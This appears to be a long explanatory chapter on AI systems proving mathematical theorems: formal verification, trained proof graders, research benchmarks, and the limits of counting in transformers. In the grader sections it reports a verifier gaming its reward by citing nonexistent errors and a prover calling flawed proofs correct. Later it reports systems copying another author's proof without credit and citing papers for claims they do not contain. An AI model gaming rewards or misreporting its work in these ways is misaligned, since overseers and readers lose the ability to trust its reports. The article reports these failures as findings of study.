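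AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, the DeepMind algorithm that had learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. The model proposed steps, a search tried combinations of them, and Lean checked the results. Each verified proof became training material, which helped the model prove harder statements.

During the contest, the system also generated variants of each problem it was working on and trained on them until it could solve the original. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* calls this *test-time reinforcement learning*. It helps when every attempt in a group fails, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from. The model may still be able to prove a special case, and training on that can raise its chance of proving the original.

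AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five of the 609 contestants solved. Another system solved a geometry problem, bringing DeepMind's total to 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Lean can check a combinatorics proof as strictly as an algebra proof, so the lack of a verifier cannot explain these failures.

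### Short answers and proofs in 2025

Most models did not train in Lean, and in 2025 they were far better at finding answers than at writing proofs. *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities*, which Grok's maker xAI commissioned from the research group Epoch AI, found that Grok 4 scored 88% on three school competitions with short answers. It scored 12% on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires proofs, or 21% with a prompt that encouraged fuller answers. No attempt earned more than three of the seven points for a problem. Epoch AI suggested that models did badly on such problems because proofs in ordinary language are hard to verify, which made it less clear how to use reinforcement learning on them.

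An Olympiad problem from 2024 shows why checking the final answer isn't enough. Turbo the snail has to cross a grid from the top row to the bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column contains more than one. When Turbo meets a monster, he goes back to the top but remembers where it was. The task is to find the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a crossing, and the answer is three, however large the grid. In several of ten trials, Grok 4 answered three but gave a strategy that doesn't work. The strategy uses two attempts to find the monsters in two neighbouring columns and then zigzags between those columns, which is impossible if the monsters are in diagonally adjacent cells. If only the final answer were checked, these solutions would get full marks, and training would reinforce the faulty argument.

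Epoch AI's explanation is persuasive but incomplete. Many of Grok 4's Olympiad answers gave only a result with no argument, partly because of how it had learned to present its work. Unreleased systems from Google and OpenAI scored 83% on the same problems. Lin Yang of UCLA reported the same score with the already public Gemini 2.5 Pro by having it check and revise its proofs. Some mid-2025 models could therefore write good Olympiad proofs but needed a way to tell them from bad ones.

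### Graders for proofs in prose

Over the next year, developers narrowed the gap partly by moving more work into Lean. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that two systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each wrote Lean proofs solving all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. A third system, Gauss, wrote about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify prizewinning proofs about packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions.

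Other researchers trained models to grade proofs written in prose. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, asked mathematicians to score a sample of model-written proofs. They gave 1 to a complete proof, 0.5 to a sound one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to a fatally flawed one. The researchers then trained a verifier to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

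A verifier could earn this reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score while citing errors that weren't there. So the researchers trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to check whether the reported errors were real. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before.

Shao and colleagues then trained a model to write proofs and to assess its own work. Before this training, it tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults. The new reward was

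0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (score of the self-assessment)

A worthless proof gets a reward of 0 if the model calls it correct and 0.24 if the model accurately describes the fatal error. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing its mistakes before it submits the proof.

As the proofs improved, their remaining errors became harder to find, so the verifier needed new examples. The researchers ran the verifier many times on each proof and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human graders entirely. With a large search at answer time, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, as graded by experts, compared with a best human score of 90.

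NVIDIA used a similar approach at the 2026 Olympiad. Its system had no access to Lean, other tools or the internet, and it scored 30 out of 42, one point above the threshold for gold. For each problem, three versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra wrote 384 proofs in the first round. Two versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable. If no proof passed, the system revised the best candidates and tried again.

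Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule and some alternatives on 300 proofs, most of them difficult to judge:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Incorrect proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 judgements from the stricter of the two versions | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 judgements from both versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of the 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of the 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

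Rejecting four-fifths of the correct proofs does less harm than accepting a flawed one, which ends the search. Rejected proofs stay in the pool, where the system can revise them or submit one if nothing better turns up.

The 1.1% figure is probably too low, because a jury of three other models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, decided which of the 300 proofs were correct. At the Olympiad, both this jury and NVIDIA's own graders gave too much credit to the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, which the official graders gave only one point each. Models from different companies can evidently miss the same errors, so adding judges will not remove every mistake.

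AI graders also did badly on planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes into correct solutions from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and asked 20 models to mark the 48 altered solutions. Two human experts agreed with each other more closely than any model agreed with them. But even the experts, marking on a scale from 0 to 7, gave the same mark only 58% of the time and came within one point of each other 85% of the time. Training a model on expert marks would therefore not make its grading as certain as a proof check in Lean.

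Some grading errors do not affect training. Reinforcement learning uses each proof's advantage, which is its score relative to other proofs of the same problem, so a grader that marks every proof one point too low produces the same advantages as a perfect one. *QED-Nano* (2026) therefore compared graders by how closely their advantages matched those of a reference grader. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, did about as well as the alternatives and was much cheaper to run. Errors that favour one kind of bad proof are more dangerous, because training will teach the model to write more proofs of that kind.

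### Is a verifier enough?

Metz gives the popular explanation that AI has advanced fastest in mathematics and programming because companies can define right and wrong there, whereas the distinction is harder to pin down in creative writing or philosophy. The history of proofs supports this, except that developers had to make prose proofs checkable. They did so, with some errors, by paying experts to grade examples and then training models on the grades.

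A verifier does not guarantee success. Every task in the Reasoning Gym library has one, along with a program that generates unlimited examples. Yet in 2025 the strongest models that Stojanovski and colleagues tested got less than half of the harder games and pattern puzzles right, while doing relatively well in mathematics. The benefit of training also depends on what the base model has already learned. After training on the library's mathematical tasks, one small model gained 9.7 percentage points on a separate set of competition problems, while another of similar size gained 1.1.

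Item counting is the clearest case of a task that models do unreliably even though one line of code can check the answer. Reasoning Gym has a letter-counting task, and *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) includes it among its selected tasks. Yet *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found that small open models were unreliable at counting letters, and that some answered "1" to almost everything. Larger models fail on longer inputs. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count identical symbols. The median limit of reliable counting was 50 items, and the highest was 627.

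Developers may have given their models little practice at counting, and general training in reasoning has not made up for it. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. With it on, the models used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median change in the counting limit was zero.

Training directly on long strings would also produce many groups with no correct answer. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a narrow range of lengths, so a model trained on strings far beyond its limit would almost never receive a reward. A developer could start just below the limit and lengthen the strings gradually, as Stojanovski and colleagues did with backwards spelling. How far that would raise the limit depends on whether a transformer can keep an exact count at all.

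## Which mathematical problems models solve and which they do not

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so models' scores on it are a convenient record of how quickly they have improved at mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of the 42 points. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that chose that year's problems, marked the solutions by the contest's rules. In 2025, the company's Gemini Deep Think earned 35 points, and according to Google DeepMind (2025) the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its solutions. OpenAI, which had not officially entered, also announced a gold-medal score. GDN Online reported that three former medallists had graded its model's solutions.

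In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI models had earned full marks on the Olympiad problems. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did the same. Xiaohongshu said the organisers had received the AI solutions for grading, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. The investor Deedy Das later tested four more models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, outside the contest and reported 42 points for each.

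An Olympiad problem has a known solution that a very good school pupil can find in an hour or two. Several models now get full marks, so the contest no longer separates the best ones, and it never measured how well they would do on unsolved problems.

### Three results and the work they needed

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved the *unit distance conjecture*, which the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs, because most points have four neighbours and each pair uses two points. Erdős knew of slightly better arrangements, but he conjectured that for any fixed δ above zero, the best possible count eventually falls below n¹⁺ᵟ as n grows. The model found arrangements that stay above this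 bound for some fixed δ. Nobody would have noticed them by drawing dots, because n¹⁺ᵟ grows only slightly faster than n when δ is small. If δ were 0.01, for example, n¹⁺ᵟ would be ten times n only when n reached 10¹⁰⁰.

In comments that OpenAI published, the mathematician Noga Alon said that the construction uses fairly sophisticated tools from algebraic number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), no one had successfully applied ideas from that field to this problem before, and human mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

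The *Jacobian conjecture* concerns maps that send each point to new coordinates that are polynomials in the old ones. The map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map undoes the first. In two dimensions, for example, the map from (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had discovered using Claude Fable 5 (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). Such a counterexample consists of three polynomials, which may be extremely hard to find, but anyone who has them can compute the determinant and confirm that two different points land in the same place.

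OpenAI's proof of the Kakeya conjecture, released on 26 October, could not rely on a single construction, because it had to cover every set that contains a needle of length one pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but the conjecture is that covering it with tiny boxes takes almost as many boxes as covering a solid body. Mathematicians had already proved this in up to three dimensions, and Hindustan Times reported that the new proof covers any number of dimensions. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), the model proved a stronger statement from 1991, the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus.

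### What announcements leave out

These results show that models can do each kind of work at least once, but give little evidence of how often they succeed. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture to the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Terence Tao (2026) objects that most public evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and the overlap with earlier literature.

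OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is a good case for applying this list because the company disclosed more than usual. It published over 700 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of results. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported that the company had given its agents about 4,000 problems, so they solved roughly 9%, which is far more informative than the count of 372 alone. But OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell whether these were the deepest problems, those in particular fields or a fairly random selection.

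Failed attempts also affect the cost of a result. OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed for ten results it announced in August cost about $2,000, according to Science Media Centre España's *OpenAI announces the results of ten mathematical research problems*. In October, OpenAI reported an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation per result. If such an average covers only successful attempts, and failed attempts cost as much, the real cost per result at a 9% success rate is about eleven times that average.

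Humans seem to have given little guidance in October. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* repeated a report that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, quotes an encouraging line from the prompt, which told the model that it should resolve the problem even if it was open. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was different because Alpöge set its direction.

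Overlap with earlier work is the hardest of Tao's points to assess. Gowers (2026), in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, recalled that for many of the first "solutions" to Erdős's problems, a model had simply found the answer in the literature. Sometimes the literature contains most of the answer. One of OpenAI's August results was the first example of a non-sofic group, a group that finite rearrangements cannot approximate in a certain sense. The example was new, but two recent papers had made important progress towards it. Scientific American reported that OpenAI's first press release did not mention those papers, although the company's mathematicians had tried to credit the ideas properly in the paper on the result.

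A large release also contains mistakes in proofs that no program has checked. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

### First Proof

The mathematicians who run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems, removed most of these uncertainties by running the tests themselves. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten problems from the contributors' own research. The contributors had proofs of at most eight pages, none of which had appeared online. The team first tried each problem on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and kept only those that none solved. It dropped two candidates because models showed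 that the answers followed quickly from published work.

Four systems then received all ten problems and had 24 hours to return proofs without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three, built by academic teams, were *harnesses*, which are programs that call public models repeatedly and combine their work. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one. To pass, a proof had to be essentially flawless or need only minor revisions.

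Across all four systems, seven problems received at least one passing proof, more than most of the systems managed alone. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, credits the best system, ProofCouncil, with six or seven problems, depending on how one treats a borderline case, and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with four or five. ProofCouncil used the same ChatGPT model but could consult Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. According to Tao, the computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem.

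Three systems solved Problem 2, in discrete geometry, by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar result. Some of them copied his phrasing and even his labels without citing him. On Problem 5, about equations with random terms, one system found a correct approach that differed from the human proof and impressed the referees. Howlett also describes a problem where a model carried out a strategy that the human authors had considered but found too tedious. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry.

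The proofs tended to treat routine steps meticulously and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Sometimes a solution attributed a crucial claim to "standard arguments" or to a paper that did not contain it. This can mislead readers, because the careful parts make the whole proof look trustworthy. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) leaves out the system with the most errors and keeps the 16 remaining proofs on which the referees agreed. Of these, 13 were flawed and three were correct. The figures suggest that most of the clear verdicts were negative, but they are not an overall error rate, since they exclude every proof on which the referees disagreed.

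First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems for its third batch, released in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege (which runs on Claude Opus 5.5) three, and the open-weight system Humanize none. Siege submitted nothing for five of the problems and received zero for each, on a scale that went down to −1. The top score rose from six or seven to nine in four months, probably because the models improved, but each batch had only ten problems, and they were different each time.

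### Elementary errors inside proofs

A model can choose a good strategy and still get one line of a proof wrong. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) studies such mistakes with a benchmark called ProofGrid. Its 15 tasks require models to write proofs, check them or fill gaps in them. Most use propositional logic, which deals with statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "if". The proof language is simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and the problems require no mathematical knowledge, so a model can't succeed by remembering a theorem. A program checks each proof, ignoring small notation slips, and finds the first real error.

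ProofGrid tested 24 models released from late 2024 onwards. On one of its easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The three scored within four points of each other on MATH 500, a set of short-answer problems. OpenAI's o4-mini, with a reported 99.5% on a 2025 school competition, scored only 6% on a harder ProofGrid task, and every model failed the hardest tasks.

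Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write a faulty step in a proof but reject the same step when they see it alone. Even the best models did this. For example, a model that has established only "A or B" may go on to use A as if it were established, but correctly answer no when asked separately whether "A or B" implies A. The model evidently has the knowledge to avoid the error but does not reliably apply it in the middle of a long argument.

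### Sixty-eight open Erdős problems

First Proof's problems all had human solutions, whereas FrontierMath Erdős contains only problems that were still open in August 2026. Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester released this benchmark on 1 September 2026. Bloom runs a website that catalogues problems Erdős posed or popularised. From the 652 still unsolved, he picked the ones he considered most interesting and difficult, which became 68 separate conjectures. A human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

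Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model has to prove or disprove it. The model gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It can use a computer algebra system and an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers, but not the internet. A version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI had not yet released solved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

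Adamczewski and Bloom then made many more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, often with larger budgets, and it solved three further conjectures:

| Problem | What GPT-6 Astra proved | Verdict on the conjecture | Successful attempts | Cheapest success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some sets of n whole numbers have different sums for all their subsets, although their largest member is a tiny fraction of 2ⁿ | False | 2 of 4 | $405 |
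| 74 | Graphs that are close enough to two-colourable never need more than three colours | False | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| 126 | The sums of pairs from any n whole numbers involve at least a constant times √n different primes | True | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| 548 | A graph with enough edges contains every tree of a given size | True | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | For every fraction α from 1 up to 2, excluding some two-colourable graph limits an n-vertex graph to about nᵅ edges | True | 1 of 3 | $617 |

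Problem 1, which dates from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums. The powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős asked whether the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The smallest value previously achieved was about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because the fraction can be as small as one likes when n is large enough.

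The additional attempts brought the total cost to over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. GPT-6 Astra's chance of success appears to have varied enormously between problems. It solved two of the conjectures every time but failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 others. If it had even a 2% chance of success on each of those attempts, the chance of all of them failing would be only about 3%. Solving the rest with more attempts of the same kind would therefore have been expensive.

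By 29 October, the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by a different model in OpenAI's October release. These outside solutions do not count towards any model's score, because OpenAI worked under its own conditions. But they show that the 3% score from August was a poor guide to what the strongest models could do two months later.

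The 3% was also a conservative measure of mathematical ability at the time, because a model might find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, whose proof takes 18 pages in prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked one deep theorem that the prose proof could cite.

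### Why many Erdős problems suit models

Many of the early reports of AI solving open mathematics involved Erdős's problems, which suit models in several ways. Most come from number theory and combinatorics, and many can be stated in a line or two. A model can start on them without first learning a specialised theory, and people can translate the statements into Lean fairly easily. An open-source library that Google DeepMind maintains already had formal versions of 50 of the 68 benchmark conjectures.

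There are also many Erdős problems. Bloom's site listed 1,217 in September 2026, and a system can try every one and report whichever it solves. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that ran a proof-search program on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and variants. It resolved nine statements (about 2.5%) from seven problems. Tao said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (April 2026) that models are good at searching long lists for easy problems, which people find tedious, and that their scattered successes sat among many unreported failures.

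Some problems on such a list are easy but remain open because hardly anyone has tried them. Bloom writes that many of the problems AI had solved were obscure until his website made them popular, and that straightforward changes to known techniques were enough to solve them. He makes exceptions for the unit distance problem and two others, which were famous and the subject of numerous papers. The length of the list and the lack of attention to many of its problems can explain why models solved so many, but not why they solved problems that specialists had worked on for decades.

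### Are models better at counterexamples than at proofs?

As of August 2026, nearly all of the most famous problems that models had solved were settled by a counterexample or some other construction. They included the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture and the existence of a non-sofic group. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, asked whether models have a special talent for such problems. He saw two obstacles to saying so: defining a counterexample and explaining why models should be good at finding them.

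A natural definition of a counterexample is an object that lacks a property every object of its type was supposed to have. Gowers tests this definition on a theorem of Ivan Vinogradov, usually stated as saying that every odd number beyond some point N is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that however large N is, some odd number beyond it is not such a sum. Vinogradov refuted that claim by proving that a suitable N exists, so by the definition this N is a counterexample. But no mathematician would describe his work that way, because the main difficulty was proving something about every large odd number, and finding N was secondary.

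Other statements have almost the same logical form but are clearly examples. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved that in every dimension there are two normed spaces (spaces with a way of measuring length) that are about as different from each other as possible. The hard part was finding the spaces. Whether a result counts as an example therefore depends on which part of it is hard, not just on its logical form. Gowers adds that mathematicians look for objects even when they prove ordinary theorems, such as an intermediate property that connects the assumption to the conclusion.

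The five Erdős solutions illustrate Gowers's point well, although he wrote before they came out. Epoch AI describes Problem 74 as disproved by a counterexample. The conjecture was that however strictly one limits a graph's departures from two-colourability, some graph within the limit needs infinitely many colours. To refute it, GPT-6 Astra had to find one limit for which no such graph exists. That limit plays the same role as Vinogradov's N, and the main work was proving that no graph within it needs infinitely many colours. Problem 571 counts as a proof, but the model had to supply a suitable graph for each fraction. The five solutions are usually divided into three proofs and two disproofs. Dividing them by the kind of work gives three general theorems and two constructions, with Problem 74 among the theorems and Problem 571 among the constructions.

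Gowers suggests that models also benefit from knowing a great deal of mathematics and working fast enough to make many unsuccessful attempts. They should therefore do well when the best method is to try a lot of fairly familiar ideas until one works. Some ways of finding examples are like this, such as going through a stock of standard objects or choosing an object at random and proving that it probably works. Others require judgement about whether an approach is making progress. For instance, a mathematician may leave an object unspecified, start proving things about it, and work out from the proof what it has to be.

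He calls this judgement a "nose" for progress. A rough calculation shows why it could matter. Suppose that each step of a proof offers ten plausible ideas and only one sequence works. A six-step proof then has a million possible paths, which a fast system might be able to explore, but a 20-step proof has 10²⁰, which is too many. A mathematician who can rule out all but two ideas at each step has only about a million paths left in the 20-step proof.

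Gowers's evidence for the difference is informal. Experts who examined AI solutions often told him that they were amazed at first, but then saw that the approach was not very new and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. His own conversations with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro often ended with a claim to have reduced his question to a narrower one. After five such replies without obvious progress, he was less impressed. He offers two reasons models might be slow to develop a nose for promising approaches. Published proofs leave out the dead ends from which a model could learn, and a fast system has less need to avoid them. As one remedy, he proposes penalising a model during training for exploring too many dead ends. He expects models to overcome the difficulty, probably quite soon.

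The autumn results largely remove the original reason for thinking that models favour counterexamples. OpenAI's October release included the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", which rules out zeros of the zeta function in a strip of fixed width. Roberts's *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* reported Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University as saying that it would have earned a human an instant Fields Medal. The Kakeya proof followed within three weeks and a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis within seven. All three results are statements about every object of some kind. Models also continued to produce constructions. One is OpenAI's faster method for multiplying n-by-n matrices, which takes about n²·²⁵ operations, although a later OpenAI paper also contains a proof that no method can do better, according to Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November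 2026).

It is much less clear whether these proofs also count against Gowers's own explanation. A system that tries many familiar ideas can find theorems as well as examples. The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem look like a huge search. The October results suggest less searching, since most came from a single agent and an average of three hours of computation. But a model can try and abandon many ideas in three hours, and OpenAI has published the model's reasoning for only ten of the problems.

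A proof would convince Gowers if it surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used an unexpected method to improve greatly on the best known bounds. The method should be hard to find by accident but seem natural in hindsight. GPT-6 Astra's proof of Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, has some of these qualities. The conjecture is that a graph with n vertices and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k vertices, if n is at least k. For k = 3, this means that a graph with more than n/2 edges has two edges that share a vertex.

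For every possible ordering of the graph's n vertices, the proof counts the vertices that share an edge with the first one. If the graph has m edges, these counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!. An induction on the tree shows that the total is at most (k − 2)n! if the graph does not contain the tree. Dividing both expressions by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more edges must contain the tree. Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. It is natural in hindsight, but a fast search might also find such a short argument by chance.

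An experiment could separate the two abilities better than a single impressive proof. Gowers suggests giving carefully chosen problems to weaker models that have seen little of the mathematical literature. The number theorist Peter Sarnak has proposed a version of this, which *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes as his "AlphaZero Test". A theorem prover would have to decide whether the Ramanujan conjecture is true, given only its elementary statement and no outside data or theory. The conjecture bounds the coefficients obtained by multiplying out a certain infinite product, so understanding it takes very little background. Mathematicians proved it in the 1970s using the deep theory behind the Weil conjectures, and the model would have to develop its own ideas in place of that theory.

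## Why exact counting is hard for a transformer

A transformer's attention step averages information from tokens, and you can't tell from an average how many things went into it. A model that attends equally to every token computes the same average for "a b" as for "a b a b", although the second sequence has twice as many a's. To recover a count, the model also needs the sequence's length. It can get this from *positional encodings*, which are numbers in each token's embedding that mark its place.

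*When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) examines what else exact counting requires. In its *query-count task*, a model receives a sequence of tokens and must report how many times the last token occurs in the sequence. For "a b a c a", the answer is 3. The difficulty depends on the length of the sequence (n), the number of different tokens in the vocabulary (m), and the embedding dimension (d), which is how many numbers represent each token. A large language model might have an m of about 100,000 and a d of about 4,000.

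### Counting by averaging

One method gives every token its own direction in space. With three tokens and three dimensions, the vectors could be

a = (1, 0, 0), b = (0, 1, 0), c = (0, 0, 1)

These vectors are perpendicular, meaning the *dot product* of any two (multiply the matching entries, then add) is zero. If the model gives each token in "a b a c a" a weight of 1/5, the average is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). This is a histogram in which each entry is one distinct token's share of the sequence. The last token is a, so the model takes the dot product of the average with a's vector to get 0.6, then multiplies by the length, 5, to get the count, 3. A single-layer transformer can do this for sequences of any length.

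However, a d-dimensional space can contain at most d perpendicular vectors, so the method needs d to be at least m. Suppose the three tokens share two dimensions, with a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8). The average for the same sequence is now (0.72, 0.36). The single c adds 0.6 to the count of a's, so the model gets 0.72 × 5 = 3.6, which rounds to 4.

A smaller overlap might not change the answer. If c counted as only 0.1 of an a, the model would get 3.1 and round it to 3, and it would take five or more c's to make the answer wrong. Counts are whole numbers, so nearly perpendicular vectors are often good enough. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) make this point in *Counting in Small Transformers* to argue that d doesn't strictly have to be at least m. Some of their small models learned to count almost perfectly with 32 different tokens and fewer than 32 dimensions, but the sequences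 were only ten tokens long, and small overlaps add up in longer sequences.

Yehudai and colleagues calculated how large the error can become. If m is at least 2d, and all the vectors have length 1, some pair must have a dot product of at least 1/√(2d − 1), ignoring its sign. Take a sequence that consists half of one of these tokens and half of the other. The count will be off by at least

(n/2) / √(2d − 1)

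When the number of tokens n equals the number of dimensions d, the minimum error is about 0.35√n. A model with 4,096 dimensions that reads 4,096 tokens would miss the true count of 2,048 by at least 22. For a 20-token sequence of the same kind, the minimum error is only 0.11, which rounding to the nearest whole number would remove.

### Counting by attending only to matches

The other method uses attention to ignore everything except copies of the last token. Suppose each matching token gets a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0. By the formula for attention weights, each a in "a b a c a" then gets a weight of

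e⁵ / (3e⁵ + 2) ≈ 0.332

This is close to 1/3. In general, if there are c matches, each gets a weight of about 1/c. A positional encoding that marks the last token lets the model pass this weight to the next step, which has to turn 1/c back into c.

The vectors now need to differ only enough for the scores to separate them, and don't have to be perpendicular. Behrens and colleagues show that roughly log₂ m dimensions can be enough, or 19 for a vocabulary of 100,000. But the scores have to rise with the length of the text. If each a scores 5 and every other token scores 0, three a's among 1,000 tokens would each get a weight of about 1/9.7, because the 997 other tokens together receive more weight than the a's do. The model would then report ten instead of three. A model whose learned scores suit short sequences can therefore miscount in long ones even if it uses the right method.

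Turning 1/c back into c is also difficult, because the weights for neighbouring counts get very close together:

1/c − 1/(c + 1) = 1 / (c(c + 1))

The weight differs by about 0.009 between counts of 10 and 11, but by only 0.0001 between counts of 100 and 101. At a count of 100, an error of 0.00005 in the weight shifts the answer by half a count.

The network that follows attention in each layer has to do this inversion. In its simplest form, each of its units adds one bend to an otherwise straight graph, so the network can only approximate the curve 1/x with straight pieces. Yehudai and colleagues conclude that its width, the number of units, must grow in proportion to n, but that appears too strong. A straight line through the correct points for 100 and 110 is off by less than 0.25 at every count in between, and at higher counts a single piece can cover a wider range. The number of pieces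 therefore only has to grow like √n, to about 100 for counts up to 10,000. The width must still grow with n, though, and a trained model's width is fixed.

### Limits on models of fixed size

Neither method has to be the best one, so Yehudai and colleagues also looked for a limit that applies to other methods. They consider N copies of one token followed by a query token, and prove that for some such sequence

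error ≥ N/2 − KR / (m^(1/d) − 1)

R is the maximum length of a token's vector. K is an upper bound on how much the whole network can magnify a difference between two inputs. It equals (HK₁K₂)ᴸ, where L is the number of layers and H is the number of attention heads in each layer (a head is one set of attention weights). K₁ and K₂ are the corresponding bounds for the two parts of a layer.

In the proof, u and v are the two tokens whose vectors are closest together. One sequence is made entirely of u's, and the other has N v's and a final u, so the correct answers differ by N. But the inputs are nearly the same, because u and v are at most 2R/(m^(1/d) − 1) apart, and the network can magnify that difference by a factor of at most K. If the resulting difference is less than N, the model must be wrong on at least one of the sequences.

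As the vocabulary grows, m^(1/d) grows too, so the guaranteed error rises. As the dimension grows, m^(1/d) approaches 1, the fraction becomes very large and the guarantee weakens. (The paper's own commentary on the formula has the effect of m the wrong way round.) For m = 100,000 and d = 4,096, m^(1/d) is about 1.0028, so

error ≥ N/2 − 355KR

Even if K and R were both 1, the formula would guarantee an error only once N passed 710. If each of 32 layers could double a difference, K would be about 4.3 billion, and N would have to exceed three trillion. The proof also leaves out positional encodings, which the matching method relies on, so it is better evidence about averaging than about transformers in general.

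The related task of finding how often the most frequent token occurs has a firmer limit, though only for one-layer models. Suppose no token appears twice within either half of a sequence. The highest count is then 2 if the halves share a token and 1 if they don't. To distinguish these cases, the attention step has to carry enough information about the whole first half to compare it with the second. Its capacity is roughly the dimension times the number of heads times the bits of precision in each number. This product must grow at least in proportion to the sequence length or the vocabulary size, whichever is smaller. With 4,096 dimensions, 32 heads and 16 bits, the product is about two million.

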